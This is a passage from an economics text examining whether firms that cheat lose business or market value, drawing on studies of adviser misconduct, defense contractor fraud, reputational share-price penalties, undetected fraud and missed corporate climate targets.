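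Studying a whole profession is one way to avoid much of this problem. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) does this for American financial advisers. According to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*, the study used the disciplinary records of 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015, which are public in a database called BrokerCheck. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was over 15 percent.

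Employers did react to misconduct, and about half of the advisers involved lost their jobs, although some might have left anyway. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Egan and colleagues reported that 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found new ones in financial services, which PLANADVISER says happened within a year. So out of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 50 kept their jobs, 22 found work elsewhere in the industry and 28 were out of it, at least for a time.

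Hiring these advisers was risky. Advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, and about a third of them were repeat offenders. Enough firms hired them anyway to undo part of the punishment.

Egan and colleagues attribute this to differences between customers. Misconduct was concentrated at firms that served ordinary retail customers, and in counties with less educated, older and higher-income populations. They argue that some firms "specialize" in misconduct and serve people who are unlikely to check an adviser's record, while others use a clean reputation to attract more sophisticated customers. The advisers who found new jobs tended to move to firms with more past misconduct and lower pay, so their records still hurt their careers.

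The geographic pattern could have other causes. Older people with high incomes may have more money invested, for instance, and so more reason to complain. The records also leave out any misconduct that nobody reported. But the explanation accounts for how honest and dishonest firms can both survive when anyone can look up their advisers' records. Suppose 30 of every 100 investors check the records and choose firms with clean ones. A firm that serves only the other 70 will lose hardly any customers when another of its advisers is caught, because its customers don't check.

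## Do government contractors lose work after cheating?

Government agencies often learn from a lawsuit or an investigation that a contractor may have defrauded them, whereas many clients of dishonest financial advisers never check their advisers' records. US agencies have mostly kept buying from these contractors, although small contractors have lost much more business than large ones.

### What agencies do after an accusation

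The US False Claims Act lets private whistleblowers sue firms on the government's behalf for defrauding it, and receive up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) used 296 of these suits, filed between 2000 and 2012, to study how federal agencies treated the accused firms.

The act has provisions to ensure that each suit gives the government new information, so the agency learned of the allegation at roughly the filing date. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also used court filings rather than newspaper reports, which tend to cover the most sensational cases. They looked at each firm's contracts with the agency over the four years around the filing. Because the suits were filed at different times, the researchers could compare the change in a newly accused firm's contracts with the change in other firms' contracts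 over the same period. Without that comparison, they might have mistaken a general rise or fall in government spending for a response to the allegation.

Agencies did not reduce the total dollar volume of their contracts with firms accused of cheating. That may be sensible, because the government eventually declines to prosecute most of these cases.

After an allegation, agencies did replace about 14 percent of cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones, mainly when buying services. A cost-plus contract pays a firm its reported costs plus a profit, so the firm can gain by exaggerating those costs. For example, if a firm spends $9 million maintaining radar equipment for the Air Force and bills another $1 million for hours that nobody worked, it keeps the extra $1 million. A fixed-price contract pays a set amount whatever the work costs, so the firm bears the loss if costs overrun and gains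 nothing by exaggerating them afterwards.

In the self-enforcement condition, this change lowers g, the gain from a breach, without reducing the firm's future business. Coffee buyers who don't trust an exporter do much the same by tying the price to the world market.

A contractor can still cheat under a fixed price. It can save money by using worse materials than it promised. McLaughlin and Rowe (2019), two Air Force investigators, note in their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Fraud in the DoD*, that the government may not discover this until after it has accepted the product. A contractor can also exaggerate its expected costs while negotiating the price. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a major defense contractor that agreed to pay $428 million to resolve allegations of false cost and pricing data and double billing.

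Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that the dollar volume of a firm's government contracts fell by about 15 percent after an investigation ended in a settlement. A firm may settle just to end a case, but a settlement is still better evidence of fraud than an accusation, and agencies seem to have waited for one before buying less.

Losing 15 percent of sales to an agency is a modest deterrent. Suppose the agency buys $100 million a year from a firm that earns a 10 percent profit on the work. The firm would lose $1.5 million of profit a year. If the loss were permanent and the firm's δ were 0.9 a year, the lost profit would be worth $13.5 million today. If the agency returned to its old level of spending after two years, the lost profit would be worth only about $2.6 million. Fines aside, any fraud that gained the firm more than this would be profitable even if the government was certain to discover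 it.

The study covered firms in Compustat, a database of mostly publicly traded companies, so it provides little evidence about small private contractors. The 15 percent figure is an average, so some firms may have lost far more than others.

### Why the largest contractors lose least

An earlier study, *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999), did find large differences between firms. It examined how share prices responded to press reports of fraud in military procurement. According to McLaughlin and Rowe, the sample included 249 alleged cases at 98 companies between 1983 and 1995.

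Average abnormal returns were significantly negative when the press reported an investigation, indictment or suspension. But the share prices of the 100 largest defense contractors fell much less than those of unranked contractors. The gap remained after Karpoff and colleagues controlled for firm size, the characteristics of the fraud and whether the firm had offended before.

A fall in the share price partly reflects the fines that investors expect, but Karpoff and colleagues also tracked the firms' revenue from the government. Unranked contractors lost government revenue after the news, so the damage to their reputation cost them business. For the top 100, the changes in both share value and government revenue were negligible. If the same was true in the later period that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied, their 15 percent average could combine heavy losses at some firms with almost none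 at others.

Karpoff and colleagues call the top-ranked contractors influential, and one way these firms can influence the government is by hiring former officials. The 20 largest defense contractors hired more than 645 former government leaders, members of Congress and military officers, according to a count that McLaughlin and Rowe cite. An officer who hopes for such a job may not want to antagonize a contractor.

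The other explanation is that the government can't easily replace these firms. Only a few companies make major weapons, and sometimes only one makes a particular type. If an agency stopped buying from its only supplier of submarines, it would hurt the supplier but also lose its only source of new submarines.

McLaughlin and Rowe describe two cases that suggest different reasons for leniency toward contractors. The government suspended General Dynamics in the 1980s, then gave it contracts worth $892.2 million on the day the suspension ended and began working through a backlog of other projects. If other firms could have done this work, the government might have hired them instead of waiting. In 1989, after Boeing mishandled Pentagon planning documents, the government debarred the company's Washington office, which didn't supply any goods or services. The government could presumably have managed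 without a more valuable part of Boeing, so this looks more like a favor to an influential firm.

Comparing large contractors that have close competitors with large contractors that have none could help show whether they are protected by their influence or by being hard to replace. Influence should protect both groups, but being hard to replace should protect only those without close competitors. The top-100 ranking can't separate the two explanations because the firms near the top tend to have both advantages. The answer matters for policy because a second supplier would help if firms are hard to replace, while more independent contracting officials would help if the problem is influence.

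Agencies do withdraw business from some firms. *Choose Your Battles Wisely* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) found that companies that successfully protested against an agency's conduct or the terms of a contract went on to receive fewer and less valuable contracts and faced more cancellations. Agencies seem to have had enough freedom to buy less from these companies, even though their only offense was to protest successfully. But protesters may be easier to replace than the largest weapons makers, because firms often protest after losing a contract to a competitor.

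### Suspension and debarment

The government can also formally exclude a firm from new contracts through suspension or debarment. A suspension lasts up to 18 months or until any litigation ends, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog group calls for better oversight of contractors* (2002). Debarment lasts for a set time, usually no more than three years. Both are officially recorded and apply across the federal government, so a firm that cheats one agency can face community punishment by losing its business with all the others.

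Under US rules, agencies exclude contractors to protect the government, not to punish them. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on Contracting Fraud* (2011) says officials must judge whether a contractor is responsible now, so a conviction often leads to debarment, but not automatically. An agency may instead sign an administrative agreement that usually requires the firm to adopt a code of ethics, train its employees and accept independent oversight. Agencies can also make exceptions for an excluded firm if they have compelling reasons.

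When the exclusion ends, officials generally treat the firm like any other contractor, though they may still consider its misconduct. An administrative agreement at least imposes some burden on the firm before it returns, like the free part that the buyer of machine parts could demand.

Congress asked for the 2011 report to learn how much the Pentagon had paid over ten years to contractors with fraud cases. *Fraud Convictions and Settlements Won't Staunch Flow of Pentagon Contract Dollars*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives the totals. More than $570 billion went to over 300 companies that settled civil cases or lost them in court, nearly $400 billion of it after the settlement or judgment. Companies with criminal convictions received about $250 million, including $33 million after they were convicted. According to POGO, the Pentagon did not suspend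 or debar the vast majority of these contractors.

The convicted companies were mostly small suppliers. The Department of Defense listed contract revenue individually for 45 of them. It recorded no revenue from the department for 22 of these in the decade, perhaps because it had only their names to search for. Thirteen of the other 23 received new money after their convictions. More than half of the $33 million went to one firm, Herley Industries, which the government had excluded for about four months in 2006 and less than two months in 2007. Other exclusions on the list lasted from a few days to more than seven years.

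The civil list includes much larger firms. Boeing, for example, had a $565 million case in 2006, and the Pentagon committed more than $21 billion to the company over the decade. In POGO's database of misconduct by large contractors, only about 7 percent of more than 2,100 resolved cases were criminal prosecutions. Large firms are therefore less likely to face the convictions that most often lead to debarment.

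The $400 billion total is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it comes with no estimate of what the same firms would have received without a fraud case. A contractor whose annual Pentagon revenue fell from $10 billion to $8 billion would lose a fifth of that business and still add billions to the total. If a firm had several cases, the department counted all the money it received after the first, so Boeing's $21 billion includes several years of contracts from before its largest case.

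A later Pentagon report showed a similar pattern from 2013 to 2017. According to *Defense Contracting Fraud* (Aftergood, 2019), courts convicted 409 businesses of defense contracting fraud in that period. The Pentagon awarded more than $334 billion in contracts to firms that had faced charges, paid fines or settled fraud cases. That is the total value of their contracts, not the amount they stole. Aftergood notes that the report named only nine firms that the government had suspended or debarred. The report didn't identify the other defendants, so there may have been more.

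### Can fines do the work instead?

Fines could still deter a firm that expects to keep its contracts. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, so a firm that overbills by $1 million might have to pay $3 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. Without the per-claim penalties, overbilling would still be profitable on average if the chance of being caught were less than one in three. Delay makes fines even less of a deterrent, and McLaughlin and Rowe report that a fraud case can take three to five years.

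McLaughlin and Rowe collected 511 fraud cases between 1995 and 2018 to test whether fines work. The cases involved 96 contractors and about $13.5 billion in fines. The ten largest defense contractors had paid about $7.4 billion in penalties since 1995, less than 5 percent of what the Pentagon awarded them in 2018 alone.

McLaughlin and Rowe found little or no relationship between a firm's fines and whether it committed fraud in later years. Their estimates imply that after a $100 million fine, a firm is about 3 percentage points more likely to commit fraud one year later and about 1 point less likely five years later. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

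The study has serious limits. Its statistical tests cover only 2012 to 2017, although the 511 cases span more than two decades. The sample also excludes contractors that merged or went out of business before 2018, so it leaves out any firm that a fraud case put out of business, which may include the worst offenders with the largest penalties.

The data also seem to contain an error. The fraud variable should be 1 in years when a firm committed fraud and 0 in other years. McLaughlin and Rowe count fraud in 213 of 1,021 yearly observations, so the average should be about 0.21, but they report 0.784, which is close to the share of observations without fraud. If they coded the variable backwards, their estimates are still small but have the wrong sign.

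McLaughlin and Rowe argue that reputation doesn't restrain the Pentagon's largest suppliers, because their future business is nearly guaranteed. Their tests can't confirm this, since they measure fines rather than lost contracts. Better evidence comes from Karpoff and colleagues, who found that government revenue hardly changed at the top 100 firms.

### Making past performance count

A buyer can also give suppliers credit for good work when it awards the next contract. Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini studied an Italian utility company that announced it would score its suppliers' past performance. The suppliers improved after the announcement, which suggests that they could have done better work earlier but lacked a strong enough reason.

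Debarment is all or nothing, so an agency will rarely use it over a late delivery or careless repairs. A score can reflect these smaller breaches. Suppose a buyer treats each point on a 100-point scale as worth $10,000 when comparing bids. A supplier whose score falls from 90 to 60 must bid $300,000 less to have the same chance of winning. The buyer has no reason to waive this penalty, because it either pays a lower price or hires a supplier with a better record.

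Scoring firms on past performance might make it harder for new firms to compete, since they have no record. That would be a serious drawback, because a buyer with fewer suppliers would find it harder to replace a bad one. Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Past performance and entry in procurement*, tested this in a laboratory game in which suppliers competed on price and quality. Some scoring systems discouraged entry, depending on their design. A buyer could, for example, give newcomers an average score instead of zero.

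US agencies also evaluate their contractors and store the evaluations in government databases, together with any response from the contractor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*. Federal law generally requires officials to consider past performance when they award negotiated contracts above a certain value. In these competitions, the agency chooses the offer with the best overall value, which doesn't have to be the cheapest.

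Officials can also look up more serious misconduct in a federal database introduced around the time of the Department of Defense's 2011 report. According to the department, the database records criminal convictions, civil judgments and contracts that the government ended because the contractor defaulted. Contractors must disclose some of this information themselves, and officials must consider it before awarding a contract. Like the judge's records in Milgrom and colleagues' model, the database lets a buyer learn how a firm treated others.

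But officials only have to consider a firm's record, and they can still choose a firm with a poor one if the rest of its offer is good enough. The Italian utility's suppliers knew that their scores would count, while an American contractor may have to guess how much weight an official will give a bad rating. Even a very bad rating may not matter if only one firm can do the work.

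## How much do firms lose when misconduct comes to light?

A firm's share price reflects what investors expect from all its customers, lenders and suppliers, not just one government agency, so it gives a rough measure of the total reputational cost of misconduct. Studies of share prices suggest that firms that cheat their customers or investors lose far more than they pay in fines, while firms that harm outsiders lose little beyond the fines.

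### What is left after the fines

Researchers estimate the reputational cost by subtracting expected fines and damages from the abnormal fall in the firm's market value. If the firm had published false accounts, they also subtract the amount by which those accounts had inflated its value, because shareholders would lose that amount anyway once the figures were corrected.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A company worth $1 billion has exaggerated its profits. When the news comes out, its shares fall by 12 percent more than the market's movement would predict, a loss of $120 million. Investors expect the company to pay $15 million in fines and $25 million in damages, and the false profits had added $30 million to its value. Subtracting all three leaves a reputational cost of $50 million. At an interest rate of 5 percent, shareholders would lose the same amount if the company's profit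 fell permanently by $2.5 million a year.

In the notation of the self-enforcement condition, the remainder estimates s·π·δ/(1 − δ), the future rents that a firm loses once people know about a breach and blame the firm. The strength of the deterrent is this loss multiplied by q, the chance that people will learn of the breach and blame the firm.

### When customers or investors are the victims

In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, Karpoff and Lott (1993) studied how share prices reacted to reports of corporate fraud. For frauds against private parties, the average loss in market value was $60.8 million, according to a University of Washington news release. Fines, restitution and other legal costs came to 5.5 percent of that, or about $3.3 million.

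When a firm has falsified its accounts, estimates of its reputational loss must also exclude the value that the false figures had added to its share price. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) made this correction in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* for 585 firms that US authorities pursued over their financial records between 1978 and 2002. These firms lost an average of 38 percent of their market value over the announcements about their misconduct. Karpoff and colleagues attribute about 24.5 percent of that loss to the correction of false figures, 8.8 percent to legal penalties and 66.6 percent to reputation. A firm worth $100 million would therefore lose $38 million, of which roughly $9 million would come from the correction, $3 million from penalties and $25 million from reputation.

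For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value through false accounting, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Of the additional loss, $2.71 was reputational. Many people thought at the time that such firms got away lightly, and only 231 of the 585 firms paid a fine or civil settlement, but counting those penalties leaves out the reputational loss.

The reputational loss was larger at firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten understandings with customers, suppliers or employees. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this, since such firms have more business that depends on trust.

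### One country, two kinds of victim

The best evidence on whether the victim's identity matters comes from Britain. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used an unusual feature of British enforcement at the time. The Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until they had finished it and set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare, so investors did not have to guess how much a firm would later pay in damages.

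Armour and colleagues started with 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They were left with 40 after dropping cases where the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown, or another event could have moved the share price.

In 26 of these cases, the misconduct harmed the firm's customers or investors. In one, Abbey Life, a subsidiary of the bank Lloyds, sold mortgage products improperly and had to pay a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation. The other 14 cases involved harm to third parties. The Royal Bank of Scotland, for example, paid a £750,000 fine for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. The averages for the two groups, as percentages of the firm's market value, were as follows.

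| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Remainder | −2.31 | +0.43 |

For a company worth £10 billion, a remainder of −2.31 percent is a reputational cost of £231 million. The remainder for harm to third parties is positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

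The regulators do not seem to have regarded harm to third parties as less serious, since fines in those cases averaged 0.19 percent of market value, against 0.13 percent in the others. Other differences between the firms explain part of the gap in reputational losses. It fell from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 after Armour and colleagues controlled for firm size, industry, the size of the penalty and whether the case came after the 2007 financial crisis began, but it remained statistically significant.

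Fourteen cases are too few to prove that firms suffer no reputational loss when they harm third parties. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the average loss could be almost 2 percent. The paper's best-known result, that reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines, leaves out compensation. With compensation added to the fines, the ratio is about five.

### Why polluters mostly just pay the fine

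Pollution usually harms people who do not trade with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental laws lost significant market value, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. They concluded that the law, rather than reputation, disciplined polluters.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, reports that the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the press first reported an allegation. In the 148 cases with data on legal costs, those costs averaged 2.26 percent of the firm's value, but shareholders lost only 0.62 percent. Subtracting legal costs from the loss therefore gives a negative number, which cannot be a reputational cost.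 Investors probably already knew about some of the penalties. When cases that the press first reported at settlement are excluded, about a fifth of the loss remains after legal costs, but this remainder is indistinguishable from zero. Shareholders lost more when the fine or damages turned out to be larger, while the type of environmental harm made no clear difference.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study on the original period and then on more recent data to see whether growing public concern about the environment since 2000 had increased polluters' losses. In the newer cases share prices fell by less than before, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average.

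The contrast fits the earlier point that only counterparties have business to withdraw. A saver who learns that her bank sold other customers unsuitable products has reason to fear she will be next and can move her money. People harmed by money laundering have no account at the bank to close, and the bank's customers get the same service as before. According to Armour and colleagues, most of the studies in a 2012 survey by Karpoff also found reputational losses only where the victims had dealings with the firm.

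Even counterparties can't punish a firm if they have no alternative to it, which may be why the largest defense contractors lose so little. Households often have no alternative electricity supplier either. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) found that power companies' operating income did not suffer when they broke environmental rules, while consumers bore a burden through electricity prices. Competition between suppliers reduced that burden.

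In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Armour and colleagues argue that if firms suffer reputational losses only when they harm their own counterparties, regulators should set much larger fines for harm to third parties. They note that regulators had since imposed far heavier penalties on banks for misconduct involving foreign exchange and LIBOR, an interest rate to which many loans were tied.

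### What else the remainder might contain

Because the reputational cost is what remains after researchers subtract other losses, any error in those losses changes the estimate. Suppose that investors in the invented example had expected $50 million in damages instead of $25 million. The reputational cost would then be $25 million, half the original estimate, even though the share price fell by the same amount. Researchers usually know what a firm eventually paid, but the share price depends on what investors expected it to pay when they heard the news.

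After an announcement of misconduct, investors may also decide that the firm's managers are incompetent or that its business was never as good as it looked. A firm that has to stop a profitable practice will also earn less, even if every customer stays. A bank that made £10 million a year by selling unsuitable products loses that income when the regulator stops the sales, and the remainder would include this loss as if it were reputational.

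Armour and colleagues tested this last possibility on the cases that harmed customers or investors. The misconduct had clearly raised profits in some of these cases, such as those involving misleading advertisements, but not in others, such as those where a firm was slow to carry out customers' orders. If the remainder were lost profit from the forbidden practice, it should have been larger in the first group. They found no significant difference, but with only 26 cases, the test could easily have missed a modest one.

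Timing is a greater problem in the United States, where a case may begin with a rumor, continue with an investigation and end in a settlement and private lawsuits several years later. In their study of false accounts, Karpoff and colleagues therefore added up the share price reactions to all the announcements in a case. This total includes reactions to some unrelated news on the announcement days and misses reactions to any information that leaked out between them. The British study mostly avoids this problem and still finds a large remainder where customers or investors were the victims, so drawn-out announcements are unlikely to explain the whole American result.

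The two studies found very different losses, however. Reputation accounts for about 25 percentage points of the 38 percent fall in the American study, but the reputational loss in the British study is 2.31 percent of market value. This must be partly because the cases differ in seriousness. An investor who learns that a company's accounts were false can't trust any of its figures, whereas a large bank can sell one bad product and still have many sound ones. Armour and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith, which found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of corporate lawsuits than earlier research had. They suggest that the sample included many less serious cases. A loss of 38 percent is therefore a reasonable guide to what follows an accounting scandal, but not an ordinary breach of promise.

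Another way to check the remainder is to look at whether customers leave. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014) summarizes a study that compared 168 firms that had committed fraud with 168 similar firms. The study measured whether large customers ended their relationship with a firm after its fraud came to light, and how much those who stayed reduced their purchases. According to the summary, the fraud was costly for both the firms and their large customers. That fits the earlier evidence that switching costs keep some people dealing with cheats.

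### Fraud that nobody finds

These estimates cover only firms whose misconduct came to light. Researchers can't count hidden frauds, but the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 let them estimate the number indirectly. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny than other companies.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this episode to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. Suppose closer scrutiny exposes fraud at 9 out of every 100 former Andersen clients, while only 3 out of every 100 other firms are caught. If the two groups were equally honest beforehand, about 9 in 100 of the other firms were also committing fraud, and two-thirds of those went undetected. The hidden share would be higher if the new auditors also missed some fraud, and lower if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest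 clients.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times and that about 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in any given year. They put the resulting damage at about 1.6 percent of equity value, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. An earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), estimated that one in four frauds was detected and that one in seven large companies engaged in fraud.

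Karpoff and colleagues had guessed in their study of false accounts that the authorities catch a larger share of offenders. They compared the 585 enforcement actions with the 1,455 times that firms corrected their published accounts over the same years. If every correction was a sign of misconduct, the authorities caught about 40 percent of offenders, and if half the corrections were innocent, they caught about 80 percent. Karpoff and colleagues called these estimates very rough. The comparison leaves out any fraud that stayed hidden, because a firm corrects its accounts only after somebody has found a mistake in them.

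Whether a severe penalty deters fraud can depend on which of these figures is right. Suppose a firm inflates its value by a dollar and keeps the benefit if nobody finds out. If it is caught, it loses the dollar and another $3.08, the average in the study of false accounts. Fraud then pays on average as long as the chance of detection is below about 24.5 percent. If the chance is one in three, the firm loses an average of 36 cents for every dollar of inflation. If the chance is one in four, with the same penalty, it roughly breaks even.

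The deterrent is probably weaker than this. A manager who falsifies the accounts may sell his shares at the inflated price, and most of the later loss falls on the other shareholders. The loss may also be years away. And if the frauds that come to light tend to be the largest, someone planning a small one risks a smaller loss than the average.

### Buying back a good name

A firm may also be able to repair its reputation, which would make misconduct less costly in the long run. In *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) studied what companies do after a data breach. They chose breaches because these rarely affect what a company sells. In 2014, for instance, a disgruntled employee was responsible for a breach of staff records at Coca-Cola, which did not affect its drinks. A fall in the share price after such an event is therefore less likely to reflect other bad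 news about the business.

They also looked at 2,700 other events that the data provider RepRisk had recorded as sharp increases in a company's reputational risk. These included bad news about products, social conduct and regulatory violations. Share prices fell by about 1 to 1.5 percent around both kinds of event, and the companies' market value remained lower relative to their book value for up to five years.

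The fall of 1 to 1.5 percent after the RepRisk events does not necessarily conflict with the research on pollution, although some of the events presumably harmed third parties. The fall includes any fines that investors expected, and polluters' shares also fell by about that much before researchers subtracted the legal costs. The higher customer turnover that Akey and colleagues found after the RepRisk events is harder to reconcile with the pollution research. Some customers apparently leave after bad news, but the result does not separate those who feared for themselves from those who objected to what the company had done to others.

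Companies responded to data breaches by spending money on the people whose goodwill they needed. In the four years after a breach, they gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more to charity each year than unaffected firms did. Their political action committees, which raise and distribute campaign money, gave $100,000 to $250,000 more in the next election cycle, and companies with major government contracts increased their giving the most. Annual wages rose by $600 to $1,200 per employee when the breach exposed employees' records, but did not rise when it exposed customers' records.

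Companies showed no sign of advertising more, although Klein and Leffler's theory treats advertising as a kind of collateral for good behavior. They spent more on charity, but the increase was small compared with the damage. A company worth $10 billion loses $100 million in market value when its shares fall by 1 percent, while the largest estimate of additional giving after a RepRisk event was $1.85 million a year.

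It's hard to tell how well these repairs work. The companies' valuations stayed low for years despite the spending, but they might have been lower without it. A donation also doesn't make a company any less likely to offend again. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2026), a revised version of the study of power companies, examines whether violators change how they operate or only take symbolic steps to restore their reputation. It cites earlier research which found that companies often rely on reputational strategies.

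## Are broken public pledges punished?

Most of the misconduct in the share-price studies was illegal, and an authority or a reporter had exposed it. Breaking a public pledge is usually legal, and often nobody is responsible for checking whether the firm kept it. Most of the research on broken pledges concerns climate targets. It suggests that firms get credit for announcing a target but seldom suffer a noticeable penalty for missing it, partly because hardly anyone finds out.

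### What became of the targets for 2020

Many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a set percentage by 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined what happened to these targets at 1,041 firms, whose direct emissions made up about 5 percent of the world total.

The data came from CDP, which surveys companies about climate change every year. To exclude minor promises, Jiang and colleagues kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. These targets called for an average cut of about 24 percent.

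Jiang and colleagues counted a target as achieved if the firm reported meeting it, and as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in CDP's 2021 survey but had fallen short. If a firm kept answering the survey but stopped mentioning an unfinished target, they classified the target as having disappeared.

The table shows how many firms had each outcome, how many of them issued a press release about it, and how many of the outcomes the media reported.

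| Outcome | Firms | Press releases | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the 320 firms whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones for a later year, so not every disappearance was a broken promise. As a group, the 320 firms cut their emissions about as much as the firms that achieved their targets, but they had more often been behind schedule. Some had promised to cut their emissions to a fixed amount, which Jiang and colleagues could compare with their actual emissions in 2020. About 63 percent of these firms would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320, about 200 more firms failed without saying so, and the real failure rate was about 28 percent instead of 8.5 percent.

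The pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances, because only 15 percent of them happened in 2020. Only two energy companies reported a failure, but about 39 percent let their targets disappear, the highest share of any industry.

These results rely on companies' own reports. Firms that claimed success reported larger emissions cuts than firms that admitted failure, which gives their claims some support. Firms with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other firms in the CDP survey, so the results may not apply to companies in general.

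### Who found out

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed." In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the firm's results to see that the firm had missed it.

The press reported on the failures of three firms: FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three had acknowledged in their own reports that they missed their targets. Every firm that issued a press release about meeting its target also received media coverage. Journalists therefore seem to have relied on what companies told them. The researchers searched for articles by headline, so they would have overlooked stories that mentioned a missed target only in passing. Such stories would probably have had less effect on a firm's reputation.

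### What failure cost

Share prices did not react significantly to the missed targets. Jiang and colleagues measured abnormal returns over three days around each date when investors could have learned the outcome, such as October 11, 2021, when CDP gave them the data for 2020. They also compared firms that missed their targets with firms that met them, before and after the results came out. The firms that missed their targets did not face significantly more shareholder proposals about the environment, more negative media coverage or lower scores from environmental rating agencies.

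Jiang and colleagues tested four innocent explanations for the lack of a penalty and concluded that none accounted for it. Investors might have reacted years earlier, when a firm first fell behind, forgiven firms whose targets were unusually ambitious, blamed the pandemic, or thought that emissions hardly mattered in some industries. The one exception was that firms missing unambitious targets received a significantly lower environmental score from the rating agency MSCI than firms that met their targets.

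These tests covered only 88 failures, so they could have missed a small penalty. They also didn't measure whether customers or employees left, although a large loss of business should eventually have lowered the share price.

Kraft Heinz and FedEx may have been punished more because the press reported their failures, though two cases are weak evidence. From the day before the article to ten days after it, the abnormal return was about −5.8 percent for Kraft Heinz and −4.2 percent for FedEx. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the next year.

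Even if the headlines caused the whole fall, the deterrent would be weak. Suppose a company worth $10 billion would lose 5 percent of its value, or $500 million, if the press reported that it had missed its target. If the chance of such a report is 3 in 88, the expected loss is about $17 million. In the self-enforcement condition, s may be substantial, but q is close to zero. A company that quietly dropped its target would face an even smaller expected loss, since the press reported none of the 320 disappearances. Jiang and colleagues worry that this difference punishes companies for being honest about their failures.

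### Credit for making the promise

The media covered 89 firms' announcements of their targets, compared with 51 outcomes. Immediately after firms announced targets, two rating agencies gave them significantly better environmental scores, and media coverage of their environmental record became more favorable. The ratings of firms that missed their targets did not fall significantly.

Other companies may have noticed. Jiang and colleagues found that firms that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental performance, and they suggest that some of these firms may never have intended to meet their targets. Alternatively, firms with better records may have acted first, and public pressure may have taken longer to reach the rest.

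Studies disagree about whether investors also reward climate pledges. In a larger study, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used artificial intelligence to find 2,417 announcements in news headlines worldwide. Share prices fell an average of 0.235 percent more than expected over five days. They fell further when the target was more ambitious or the firm was more credible, for example because an outside party had checked its emissions data. Firms whose shares fell further later made larger cuts in emissions intensity, which is emissions relative to the size of the business. Investors apparently expected firms to spend money on keeping believable pledges.

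Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, found the opposite for US public companies. They identified 7,166 pledges in news articles from 2005 to 2023 and found that share prices rose by 0.14 to 0.34 percent. They think investors saw the companies as less exposed to future climate regulation.

Jiang and colleagues counted only headlines that named a target year, while Bauer and colleagues also counted new initiatives to cut emissions. The two studies also covered different countries, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. But both found that investors distinguish between pledges. In Bauer and colleagues' study, share prices did not change significantly when a pledge was unambitious or gave no details of how the company would cut emissions. Investors therefore seem to place little value on vague pledges, though such pledges may still improve a company's ratings.

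### The Business Roundtable's promise to everyone

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement on the purpose of a corporation. They belonged to the Business Roundtable, which had said since 1997 that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The new statement listed customers, employees, suppliers and communities alongside shareholders, and the signers committed to "deliver value to all of them."

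Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, examined the corporate documents of 128 public companies that had joined the statement. Many updated their governance guidelines over the next two years, but they generally added nothing that improved the position of employees or other groups. Most kept guidelines that put shareholders first. The companies also continued to pay directors in ways that tied their interests to shareholder value.

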